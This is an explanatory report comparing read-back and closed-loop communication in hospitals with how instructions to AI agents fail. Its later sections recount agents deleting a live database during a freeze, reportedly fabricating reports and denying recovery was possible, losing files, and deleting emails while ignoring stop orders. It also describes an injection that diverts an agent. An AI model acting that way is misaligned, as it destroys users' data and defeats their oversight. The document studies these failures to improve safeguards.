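In 2017 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, surveyed health workers about verbal orders. Patient Safety Solutions reports that 45% of those who received such orders read them back less than half the time. About 16% read back only 1% to 5% of orders, and 9% never did. The Joint Commission required read-back at the time.

These are self-reported estimates, and people tend to understate how often they break rules, so the true figures may be worse. On the other hand, workers who had seen problems may have been more likely to answer. In the same survey, 14% knew of an error in the past year that came from mishearing, misunderstanding or incorrectly writing down a verbal order.

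*Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* observed a higher rate in trauma teams, which closed the loop for 111 of 151 medication orders (73.5%). Emergency teams have training in this and teammates who can hear the exchange, both of which a nurse alone on the telephone lacks.

Receivers probably skip the read-back most often when they feel sure of what they heard. But confidence is a poor guide, because a nurse who mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty" usually hears "fifty" clearly. Anyone who is unsure will ask for a repeat, as pilots often do. The read-back is meant to catch errors that nobody suspects, so the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory recommends that staff make it a habit even when they are confident.

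Hospitals can also reduce the number of verbal orders. The NCC MERP recommendations restrict them to urgent situations in which the prescriber cannot write or type, and rule them out for chemotherapy. Yet some respondents to the 2017 survey estimated that a quarter to a half of all orders where they worked were verbal. One hospital investigated why doctors gave so many blood transfusion orders aloud and found that entering them in its computer system was tedious and slower than speaking.

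Some health workers in another ISMP survey thought that texting orders would be safer than speaking them. Patient Safety Solutions' *Texting Errors Revealed* (2018) reports ISMP's reply that the receiver of a spoken order at least has to read it back. The rule did require this, but the 2017 survey shows how often staff ignored it. A text message cannot be misheard, and it leaves a record of what the doctor sent. But it can still contain the wrong dose or go to the wrong person, and the doctor may never find out how the nurse understood it.

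## Does closed-loop communication help clinical teams in emergencies?

In a resuscitation, a doctor calls out orders to six or more people who are all busy with the same patient. Unlike a nurse taking an order by telephone, who knows it is meant for her, each of them may assume that someone else will act, and the doctor may not see whether anybody has. Hospitals therefore teach emergency teams to close the loop on each order. Teams seem to carry out orders faster when they do this, but they do it far less often than they are trained to. All the randomised trials so far have taken place in simulations.

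### From the order to "given"

The review *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* recommends that, in addition to the order, the repetition and the confirmation, the sender use the receiver's name and the receiver confirm when the task is complete.

Suppose the doctor leading a resuscitation says, "Anna, give one milligram of adrenaline into the vein." Anna repeats, "One milligram of adrenaline into the vein", and the doctor says "Yes". Anna injects the drug and calls out, "One milligram of adrenaline given."

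Using Anna's name makes it clear to the whole team that the job is hers. The doctor learns that the patient has received the adrenaline only from Anna's last message. After she repeats the order, the line in the vein might come loose, or a colleague might ask her to hold an oxygen mask. Without her final report, the doctor could wait for the effect of a drug that nobody had given, or order it again after it had been given and cause a double dose. The report also lets the team time the next dose. It can still be wrong if Anna doesn't notice her own mistake, and AI agents can also report a success that did not happen.

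Researchers disagree about whether this final report is part of the loop. Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024), in *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, allow up to five messages in a loop, including the report and a reply to it. They argue that confirming the completed task matters as much as confirming the order. In one of their recordings, a nurse reports giving an antibiotic by telling the anaesthetist, "Ok, so then, Cefotaxim administered." In other studies, the loop ends with the sender's confirmation.

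Closed-loop communication also cannot supply information that the order leaves out. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* reports that only 23 of 163 medication orders (14.1%) in trauma resuscitations included the drug, dose and route. None of the 21 blood orders gave both the product and the blood type, and 11 gave neither, as in "Hang a unit of blood." The hospital began the study after an incomplete order led staff to give O-positive blood to a young woman whose type was O-negative, a mismatch that can harm a later pregnancy. Repeating "a unit of blood" would not have exposed the problem, but replying "Hanging one unit of O-positive" would have given the doctor a chance to correct it.

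Many repetitions also came too late to prevent an error. The observer recorded the timing for 60 orders, and in 34 of them the nurse repeated the order only after giving the drug or blood. Those repetitions were still useful because they told the doctor what had been done. The observer never saw a nurse repeat an order both before and after giving the treatment.

### How often do teams close the loop?

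For *Communication in interdisciplinary teams*, Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues (2013) filmed 16 six-person Swedish trauma teams treating a mannequin programmed to simulate severe blood loss. Beforehand, the participants watched a five-minute video that stressed closed-loop communication, and 74% had already taken part in trauma team training. They made 319 call-outs, meaning orders or observations spoken aloud, and closed the loop on 45 (14%), fewer than three per team in sessions designed to last 15 minutes. The percentage may understate how well the teams communicated, because somebody who announces a blood pressure to the room does not always need a reply.

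Participants who had previously trained with a patient simulator closed no more loops than those who had not. Those who had attended at least two structured trauma courses closed about three times as many as those who had attended none (95% interval 1.2 to 8.2 times). These courses mainly teach the order in which to examine and treat a patient, so people may have more attention for communication once they know the medical steps well. This makes the studies of speed below harder to interpret, because a team that closes more loops may also be better at the medicine.

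Teams used closed-loop communication more often when their leaders discussed and negotiated than when their leaders gave commands. Härgestam and colleagues suggest that leaders who discuss and negotiate make it easier for others to speak up.

Real emergencies may produce even fewer closed loops than simulations. Fornander and colleagues compared four real trauma cases with four simulated ones at another Swedish hospital and found that 3.6% of remarks in the real cases belonged to a closed loop, against 7.7% in the simulations. They suspect that people in training communicate more in the way they think the instructors want. The simulated patients also seem to have been sicker, so the teams would have had more to order.

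*Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues, 2018) reviewed videos of 89 real cases of injured children at an American trauma centre. The teams closed the loop on 101 of 387 orders.

| Study | What counted as a closed loop | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Härgestam and colleagues, simulated cases | Call-out, repetition or acknowledgement, and the sender's confirmation | 14% of call-outs |
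| El-Shafy and colleagues, real cases | Audible order to a particular person, check-back, and the leader's acknowledgement | 26% of orders |
| *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, real cases | The receiver repeats the order aloud, before or after acting | 73.5% of medication orders |
| Fornander and colleagues, real cases | At least two of five messages, including the report after the task | 3.6% of all remarks |

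These figures cannot be used to rank the teams because the definitions and denominators differ too much. Some researchers define closed-loop communication even more loosely. *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training* applies the term to an exchange in which a student leader asks how often the team can give adrenaline, one nursing student answers every three to five minutes, and another points out that it is too soon for the next dose. Fornander and colleagues would not count a question and its answer, but this exchange did raise an objection to a mistimed dose.

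Some of the loops that teams left open probably did no harm. In the recordings by Fornander and colleagues, fewer than one in ten confirmations belonged to a closed loop, and most of the others were a plain "yes" or "OK". People in the same room can also watch each other work. If the leader sees the nurse push the syringe, a spoken report adds little, and every extra message competes with the others for attention.

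### Are closed loops faster?

El-Shafy and colleagues also measured how long teams took to carry out each order, which averaged 3.85 minutes. Closing the loop had a hazard ratio of 3.6 (95% interval 2.5 to 5.3), meaning that at any given moment a team was 3.6 times as likely to finish an outstanding order if it had closed the loop. The study describes these orders as completed "3.6 times sooner", which follows only if teams finish orders at a steady rate. In that case, the average order would have taken roughly 1.3 minutes with a closed loop and 4.7 without.

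The gap is large, but repetition may not explain all of it. By the table's definition, a loop counted as closed only if the leader had directed the order to somebody. Leaders did this for just 126 of the 387 orders, and 101 of those ended in a closed loop. At least 261 of the 286 orders in the comparison group were therefore not directed to anyone in particular. Such orders are likely to wait, even if someone repeats them. Härgestam and colleagues cite an earlier study by Siassakos and colleagues, which found that teams were more likely to carry out commands directed at a person than commands called out "in the air".

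Leaders may also be more careful with their most urgent orders, which teams would hurry to complete anyway. The kind of order does not seem to explain the whole difference. *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* (Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues, 2025) found that closed loops were associated with faster completion of orders for medication, intravenous lines and laboratory tests, though not significantly for intravenous fluids.

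Repeating an order or a finding could plausibly save time. *Assessment of Non-Routine Events and Significant Physiological Disturbances during Emergency Department Evaluation*, a video study of children with head injuries, found that bedside staff often had to stop working to tell the leaders their findings again. They would have avoided the interruption if the leader had repeated the finding the first time.

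Closed-loop communication can accompany slower decisions as well as faster ones. *Trauma teams and time to early management* (Härgestam and colleagues, 2016) examined how soon 16 simulated teams, apparently the same ones as before, decided to take the bleeding patient to surgery. Teams tended to decide sooner when the leader started more loops (hazard ratio 3.88) and later when other members did (0.23). Härgestam and colleagues suggest that too many messages from members may overload the team. Another possible explanation is that members of a struggling team speak up more because no decision has come. Only eight teams decided before the session ended, and the interval for the leader's hazard ratio runs from 1.02 to 14.69, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large.

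Aaberg and colleagues searched for every quantitative study of whether leaders' communication affects how emergency teams perform. They found eight, all observational and five of them in simulators, and concluded that communication had a significant effect in every one. However, at least three of the eight measured something other than closed-loop communication, such as ratings of the leader's decision-making. The outcomes were measures of the team's work, such as the time to finish a task, which can improve without patients doing any better. Leaders who communicate well may also be better doctors, which could explain the effect.

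*Unravelling technical domain barriers and non-technical skill barriers among interprofessional teams*, a 2026 survey about cardiac arrests, found that a lack of closed-loop communication predicted low scores for non-technical skills. This adds little because those skills include communication, which makes the result partly circular.

### What the trials tested

A randomised trial could separate the effect of closed-loop communication from the effect of the kind of people who use it. In a master's thesis reviewing trials of closed-loop training for health workers, Aas (2024) found four, with 197 participants in total. All four compared simulations with and without a blindfolded leader. A leader who cannot see the room has to say who should do what, and can find out only by listening whether they have done it.

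In most of the trials, the blindfolded groups closed more loops, and in two they made significantly fewer communication errors, but they did not clearly perform their tasks better. Aas rated the certainty of the main finding as very low. A small pilot trial from 2025, *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, used the same method with people learning to resuscitate animals, and its main outcome was also the number of loops.

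These trials compare two ways of teaching. Both groups could close as many loops as they liked, so even a clear result would not show whether closing the loop helps patients. The habit may also not carry over from training to emergencies. Härgestam and colleagues cite resuscitation teams that closed the loop in training but not in real cardiac arrests.

### The receiver's summary at handover

When one doctor hands patients over to another at the end of a shift, the incoming doctor has time to do more than repeat the information back. I-PASS, a widely used American handover method, has five steps: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including what to do if things change), and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor summarises in their own words what they heard and what they will do.

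Grounding theory calls this demonstration, whereas repeating a dose is display. Suppose the outgoing doctor says that a patient's potassium is low and needs checking at midnight. If the incoming doctor repeats "check potassium at midnight", both are satisfied. If the incoming doctor says, "I'll check it at midnight and give her more potassium if it's still low", the outgoing doctor may realise he forgot to mention that her kidneys are failing, which makes extra potassium dangerous.

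Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced I-PASS in nine training programmes for hospital doctors in the United States and Canada. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable harm to patients) by 30%. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* gives a starting rate of 24 errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions, so the improvement would be five or six fewer errors and about one fewer preventable adverse event. This is much stronger evidence than the trauma studies offer, because the study measured harm to patients. But it compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in the same hospitals could have contributed.

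The study also cannot show how much the summary helped, because the hospitals introduced it together with the other four steps of the method, standardised teaching and an electronic handover tool. The tool alone may account for much of the gain. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance with the handover method from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. The summary may still have contributed, since trainees who followed the method more closely may also have summarised more often.

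Audits that track each step separately can link the receiving doctor's summary to fewer errors only if they also count errors. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* tracked the steps at a Sudanese hospital, but measured only whether doctors followed them. Doctors stated how ill the patient was in only 21.6% of the first 37 handovers, and did so much more often after training. The summary probably contributes something, because it is the only one of the five steps that shows the outgoing doctor what the other has understood. Its share of the 23% could be anything from a small part to most of it.

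## Where do instructions to AI agents go wrong?

An AI agent receives a typed instruction exactly as the user wrote it, so mishearing, the error that repetition catches best, almost never happens. But agents still do things their users never wanted. In July 2025 and February 2026, three users reported that agents had deleted a live database, lost a folder of files and cleared emails out of an inbox. Two of them had told the agent to get approval before acting.

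An agent works in a loop. A language model reads the conversation so far and writes a command, a program runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads the conversation again and writes the next command. The model has only that text and what it learned in training, so an instruction that arrives intact can still fail later. The model may misread an ambiguous word or fill in a detail that the user left out. The instruction may drop out of the text before the work is finished. The text may also stop matching the files and records on the computer, for example when a command fails and the model continues as if it had worked.

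### A freeze that did not hold

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway.

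Lemkin posted screenshots of what the agent wrote when he confronted it. According to SFist (2025), the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", wrote that it had "panicked", and acknowledged a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin therefore already had a rule requiring an action preview, which would have saved his database. The agent quoted the rule after breaking it, which suggests that the rule was still in the conversation, unless Lemkin had just repeated it.

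Of the seven kinds of failure, this looks most like an instruction that the receiver understood but carried out wrongly. But the evidence that the agent understood the freeze is thin. It could repeat the words, but so could the Coast Guard crew at Haneda. It is also unclear what prompted the agent to delete the data. Its command assumed that it was free to change the live database, and its explanation that it "panicked" doesn't show why it assumed this. A language model asked to explain a mistake will give a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real one.

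If the agent had read the freeze back as "no changes without your permission" when Lemkin declared it, the read-back would have been correct and he would have confirmed it. A preview of the deletion would have exposed the problem. But the rule requiring previews was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing stopped the agent from running a command without a preview.

The agent's reports after the deletion were also unreliable. Lemkin said that it made up reports and user data to hide the damage, and that it told him recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that returns an application to an earlier checkpoint and also undoes database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. He could have checked the reports and the claim about recovery himself, by counting the records in the database and trying the rollback.

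Nearly all of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Replit's chief executive responded to the incident, so the company at least took it seriously.

### A folder that may never have existed

Within days, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works from the command line, the text window where people type commands. He published a write-up, and the site frontpage reproduces a long discussion of it from the programmers' forum Hacker News. He had been working in a test folder and asked the agent to rename it and move its files to "anuraag_xyz project".

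The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was in and would try something else. It ran a command to create the new folder next to the old one, then commands to move everything there. The old folder ended up empty, and the agent could not find the files. It then wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the later moves as successful.

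Gupta's explanation was that the new folder did not exist. On Windows, moving a file to a name that doesn't belong to any folder renames the file, so each file would have replaced the one before it, leaving only the last. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, repeats this account. Commenters on Hacker News doubted it. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name, and another showed that it asks before overwriting a file. A third noticed that the output Gupta showed had no file called "anuraag_xyz project", which the moves should have left behind. Gupta had admitted that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

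The cause is therefore unsettled, but the agent seems to have assumed its previous command had worked and moved the files without checking that the new folder existed. This is another case in which the agent understood the instruction but carried it out wrongly. The evidence that it understood is stronger here, because its commands were a reasonable attempt at what Gupta had asked for.

A read-back would probably not have helped. Gupta's request didn't specify whether the new folder should go inside the old one or next to it, and a read-back would have shown him which the agent had chosen. But "I will create the folder next to this one and move everything into it" sounds fine, and he would very likely have agreed. A check between the two steps would have exposed the failure while the files were still safe. Listing the contents of the parent folder takes one command and would have shown whether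 the new folder existed. After the move, the same check could only have confirmed that the files were gone.

An agent's task is often a chain of commands, each depending on the one before. A single report at the end, like the one that confirms a dose of adrenaline has been given, therefore comes too late for most of the commands.

Gupta wrote that he was ready to pay for Claude, a rival model from Anthropic, because he wanted an AI that doesn't accidentally delete his files. Several commenters replied that Claude had deleted theirs. One had asked it to remove a single function from a file, and it deleted the file. Another had given it a to-do list, and it started on a task already marked as done, found files where the results should go, and deleted them before writing new ones. These anecdotes are anonymous and don't show which product is safer. The to-do list story resembles Gupta's, though,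 because both agents acted on wrong assumptions about what had already happened.

The commenters also argued about whether it makes sense to ask an agent why it did something. One held that a model can only imitate a person answering the question. Another replied that the model can at least reread the record of the session, often faster than the user can, and may spot a command that failed. An agent's account of its own mistake can suggest where to look, but someone still has to check it. In Gupta's case, the theory that the folder was never created began as the agent's guess.

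### "Don't action until I tell you to"

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

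The agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, transcribes Yue's screenshot of the conversation. One of the agent's commands had a note to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

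Yue blamed compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it. Yue's main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and in the process, she wrote in a post that Willison quotes, "it lost my original instruction". The agent had worked on her test inbox, perhaps because that inbox was never big enough to trigger compaction. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to Goldman (2026) in Fortune.

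Her own explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Another user suggested that OpenClaw had standing instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three orders to stop, since those were the newest messages in the conversation. One guess is that the software passed new messages to the model only after it had finished a run of commands.

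Accounts of the damage also differ. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, Goldman writes that it deleted the user's entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. The notes in the agent's commands refer to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the user may have been able to recover them.

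If Yue is right, the agent understood her instruction and later forgot it. It had behaved well for weeks, which is better evidence of understanding than any read-back, and that still didn't protect her. The agent could have given a perfect read-back at the start, such as "I will suggest deletions and wait for your approval", and still have forgotten the instruction later. A preview just before the first deletion would have saved the emails, but only her instruction made the agent wait, and the agent no longer had it. A checked report afterwards would have shown her what was missing, which would have helped only with recovery.

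Compaction resembles a hospital handover in which the outgoing doctor never hears the incoming doctor's summary. Software condensed the conversation, and the model continued from the condensed version. Yue, the only person who knew what that version had to include, did not know that anything had changed. If the agent had shown her its remaining instructions after the compaction, she could have seen that the rule about waiting was gone.

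Yue and Lemkin had both told their agents to ask before acting. These rules were text in a conversation, like any other instruction, so they could fail in the same ways as the instructions they were meant to protect. A pilot can also forget a "hold short" instruction, but the duty to read it back doesn't come from the controller's message, so forgetting one instruction doesn't cancel the duty.

### How often do coding agents ask?

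Three incidents are too few to estimate how often agents misunderstand their users. Researchers have mostly measured only whether a model asks when a request leaves something out. Those measurements are relevant to ambiguous words and unsaid details, but have little to do with lost instructions or false reports of success, whose frequency also can't be estimated from the three incidents.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, took a well-known set of 500 real problem reports from Python software projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works, and had a language model shorten every report, leaving out important details. The agent received either the full report or the short one, at random, and could question a simulated user, another language model that had the full report and answered only from it. Ideally the agent would ask about every short report and never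 about a full one.

The neutral instructions allowed the agent to ask questions if anything was unclear, and the strongest version told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a short report and how often it asked needlessly about a full one.

| Model | Failed to ask, neutral | Asked needlessly, neutral | Failed to ask, strongly urged | Asked needlessly, strongly urged |
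| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With neutral instructions, the models failed to ask questions on 31% to 100% of the short reports. Deepseek-v2 had the lowest figure, and it asked more often when information was missing, on 69% of the short reports and 30% of the full ones. When strongly urged to ask, however, it did so on only 6% of the short reports and 4% of the full ones. Llama 3.1 did no better when urged, because it asked questions on nearly every report. Only the two Claude Sonnet models ever made the right choice on more than 80% of the reports. Sonnet 3.5 did best with a middle version of the instructions, failing to ask on 9% of the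 short reports and asking needlessly on 24% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing the problems, so a model that is skilled at a task evidently won't always check what the task is.

In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to question the simulated user, and the agents solved up to 74% more of the short reports than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and then asked about four questions, mostly about things it could not find out for itself. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions straight away and learned about as much. Deepseek-v2 often asked about details of the code that a real user might not know.

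This suggests that users would benefit if agents asked more questions, but the study has several limitations. The shortened reports were vaguer than most real ones, which tend to include error messages or snippets of code, so the gaps were unusually easy to notice and agents may miss more in practice. The simulated user was also always available and patient. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, and they tested models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

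An agent is sometimes right not to ask. Qwen 3 Coder solved some of the short reports by guessing the missing details correctly, possibly because it had seen the problems in training, and Claude Sonnet 4 made up for missing details by searching the code and trying several fixes. Wrong guesses did little harm here because they produced fixes that failed their tests, but a wrong guess about a live database or an inbox can destroy something before anyone tests it. An agent that works well by guessing about code may keep guessing when it works on a database or an inbox.

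### How often do chatbots ask?

*Ambig-SWE* studied gaps in instructions that the researchers had created, while *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations. The second study used logs of people talking to ChatGPT and Bing Chat and, for comparison, MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays the assistant for another. A language model labelled each message by its role in grounding (establishing shared understanding), such as asking for clarification, acknowledging, or correcting a misunderstanding.

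One study reports that language models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. The figure is correct, but it compares models with their users in the same conversations, where models asked for clarification in 2% of their messages and users in 6%. A fairer comparison is between models and people doing the same job. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2% of their messages, so by this measure, models ask about as often as human assistants do.

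The human assistants had less need to ask, however. Their users restated a request or corrected a misunderstanding in about 7% of messages, compared with 23% for people using a language model, assuming that no message got both labels. If misunderstandings were about three times as common with the models, asking for clarification in 2% of messages was too little for them, even if it was enough for the human assistants. The comparison is rough because the tasks in MultiWOZ differ from what people ask chatbots, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge. The labels are also imperfect. The people who checked them often disagreed at first about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, and a few wrong labels can greatly change a figure as small as 2%.

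Instead of asking, the models gave more than the user had reasonably requested in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Covering several interpretations in one long answer is tolerable when a chatbot gets a vague question, because the user can ignore the parts that don't apply. An agent can't handle an instruction like "delete the old backups" this way.

The models also acknowledged far more than their users did. Acknowledgement here covers phrases such as "I understand" and replies that repeat part of the request, such as "I can help you write a story", which grounding theory calls acknowledgement and display respectively. Shaikh and colleagues warn that these replies give a false sense of understanding, and the corrections users had to make support that warning. A chatbot that opens by restating the request seems to be reading it back, but the user learns only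 that the words arrived, which is not in doubt with typed text.

Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of conversations showed a problem at the first opportunity, and after one problem, the next message showed another 30% of the time. Asking questions early might prevent some of these runs, but some requests are hard to explain or beyond the model's abilities, and those would cause repeated trouble whatever the model asked.

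To test models directly, Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from about 1,700 opening requests in the ChatGPT logs. They trained a program to predict from the request alone what the user would do next, and kept only the requests for which its prediction was confident and correct. They counted a clarifying question as the right response if the user had gone on to correct or clarify something, a follow-up question if the user had gone on to ask for more, and a plain answer otherwise. One request that called for clarification was "I need to remove a heart."

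The tested models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They gave a plain answer in 96% of the cases that needed one but took the right initiative in only 2% of the others. About a quarter of the requests needed no question, so a model that never asked one would score about the same. The scoring is too strict in places. A user who corrected an older model might have been satisfied with a newer model's better answer, and "What causes tailbone pain?", which the benchmark counts as needing clarification, can be answered usefully without it.

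A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 54% when the prediction program told it which kind of question to ask. The test favours this method because it used requests that a similar program had already predicted with confidence. Even so, the model almost never asked by itself but could do so readily when told that a question was due, so its main weakness was in recognising when to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses the same weakness in coding agents by measuring which kinds of missing information affect whether a task succeeds and training models to ask about those.

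## What can an agent read back, and does it match what the agent then does?

Agents often guess missing details instead of asking, but they can still show the user their guesses before acting. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent that can change the shop's database to "delete the old customer records." Before deleting anything, the agent could repeat the request, state its assumptions, list its steps, show the exact command, or do a trial run that changes nothing.

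### One request, five read-backs

An agent that replies "I will delete the old customer records" is repeating the owner's request. She can read the reply in a second or two, but it only confirms that the agent received her words. The repetition would expose a mistake if she had spoken and the agent had heard "gold customer records", but she typed the request, so she learns nothing more from it.

When the agent reads back "I will delete the records of customers who have placed no order since 2023", it shows the owner what it takes "old" to mean. If she meant the records she had copied over from an earlier website, she can now correct the agent. But the wording is still unclear in some cases. The record of a customer who last ordered in June 2023 is kept if "since 2023" counts from the start of that year and deleted if it counts from the end. A customer who registered last week and hasn't bought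 anything yet has also placed no order since 2023.

An agent can make better assumptions by looking at the data first. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) describes an agent that sets up computer networks for people without the expertise. It retrieves the current state of the network, checks with the user that this fits what they want, asks for missing details, and shows the finished configuration for review. The early experiments tested how accurate the configurations were, not whether the dialogue prevented misunderstandings.

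A plan lists the steps:

1. Find the customers with no order since 1 January 2023.
2. Delete their orders and invoices.
3. Delete their customer records.

If the owner needs those invoices for her tax return, the plan shows her that her own request was at least partly a mistake. The plan can also show that the agent has forgotten something, such as an earlier instruction to make a backup first. But she has to notice that the backup is missing, which is harder than checking the steps that are listed.

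An action preview would name the live database, the table of customers, the condition "last order before 1 January 2023, or no order at all", and the number of rows, say 38,450 out of 41,200. The exact date settles what "since 2023" means, and "or no order at all" shows that new customers who haven't ordered yet are at risk. An owner who expected to lose a few hundred records will stop when she sees the count. If she typed the request into the wrong window, believing that this agent was working on a test copy, she can see the mistake from the database name. Because the preview comes just before the action, it can also reveal that the agent has forgotten an instruction since writing its plan. But many users can't read a database command, so software has to put it into plain words without changing its meaning.

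A count helps only someone who knows roughly what number to expect. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested something similar on agents by varying what their tools showed them before an irreversible change. A count that contradicted the user, such as one showing files in a folder the user had called empty, stopped earlier models about as often as a full list did. When the count showed only that a second record also matched, most of those models went ahead. People may do better, but a list of names gives an owner more to recognise than a total. In customer service, however, a list can reveal one customer's details to another.

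The software could do a trial run by deleting the records inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can undo together, then recording the result and undoing the deletion. The trial might show that deleting 38,450 customer records also deletes 112,000 reviews, because the database automatically removes anything linked to a deleted customer. Even an accurate preview of the command could miss this, since the reviews don't appear in it. A trial run also catches a command that fails halfway. It doesn't work for emails or payments, which no one can undo, and the software must make sure that the trial has no lasting effect. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often agents break rules in realistic work, classed 37 of 178 violations as actions that an agent ran as a test or by mistake.

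The table shows what each read-back adds to the ones above it.

| Read-back | Failures it can also expose | Cost to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request repeated | Misheard words | A second or two |
| Assumptions stated | Words with two meanings, details left unsaid | One sentence, read with care |
| Plan of steps | An instruction that was itself wrong, an instruction forgotten before planning | Several lines, and some thought about what is missing |
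| Action preview | The wrong recipient, an instruction forgotten since the plan, a wrongly written command | Technical details that may need translating |
| Trial run | A command that looks right but does something else | A wait, then a report to read |

None of them covers a fault that appears only in the real run, which a check of the result has to catch.

All five also describe one request at a time, but an action that is harmless alone can complete a harmful series. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a vendor's note divert the agent, which then asks for approval to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The file name and recipient look right, but sending the file would break the user's rule. The paper instead suggests a prompt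 that compares the combined effect of the steps with the original instruction, though it warns that such a summary has its own risks.

The time users spend reading confirmations adds up over a long task. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. The agent either asked for confirmation only at the end or also paused at points that a mathematical model had chosen to save time overall. People finished 13.5% faster with the pauses, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. A mistake found at the end can force the user to redo everything that followed it. One of eight people in an earlier trial said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself," but the comparison does not show whether pausing at the chosen points works better than checking every step.

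### Tests that require a "yes"

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench put an agent in the role of customer service staff, for example at an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a rulebook and a database. The rulebook tells the agent to list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. Like the aviation rule, this is compulsory and covers content as well as receipt. The score, however, depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent that changes the right record without asking can still get full marks.

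The score leaves out whether an agent got confirmation before making a change. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Calibration is the Bottleneck* by having a language model read the conversation before every change in their τ²-bench runs. Five commercial models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.8) each got confirmation for between 89% and 100% of their changes, which adds up to about 15 unconfirmed changes out of 1,004. Three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and ToolACE-2-8B) skipped confirmation for about 71% of their 716 changes. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, skipped it for about 16%.

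Many of these lapses occurred in conversations that still passed. Qwen3-14B confirmed only 34% of its changes in the shop, yet 51% of its changes there belonged to conversations that passed, so at least 16% were both unconfirmed and fully rewarded. Developers who choose or train models by this score have no reason to prefer one that asks for confirmation.

The near-perfect figures for the commercial models should be read with some caution. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it scored itself 100% in both settings. The judge also checked for a confirmation, not whether the agent had described the change accurately. An agent could describe one change, get a "yes" and make a different one without lowering its score.

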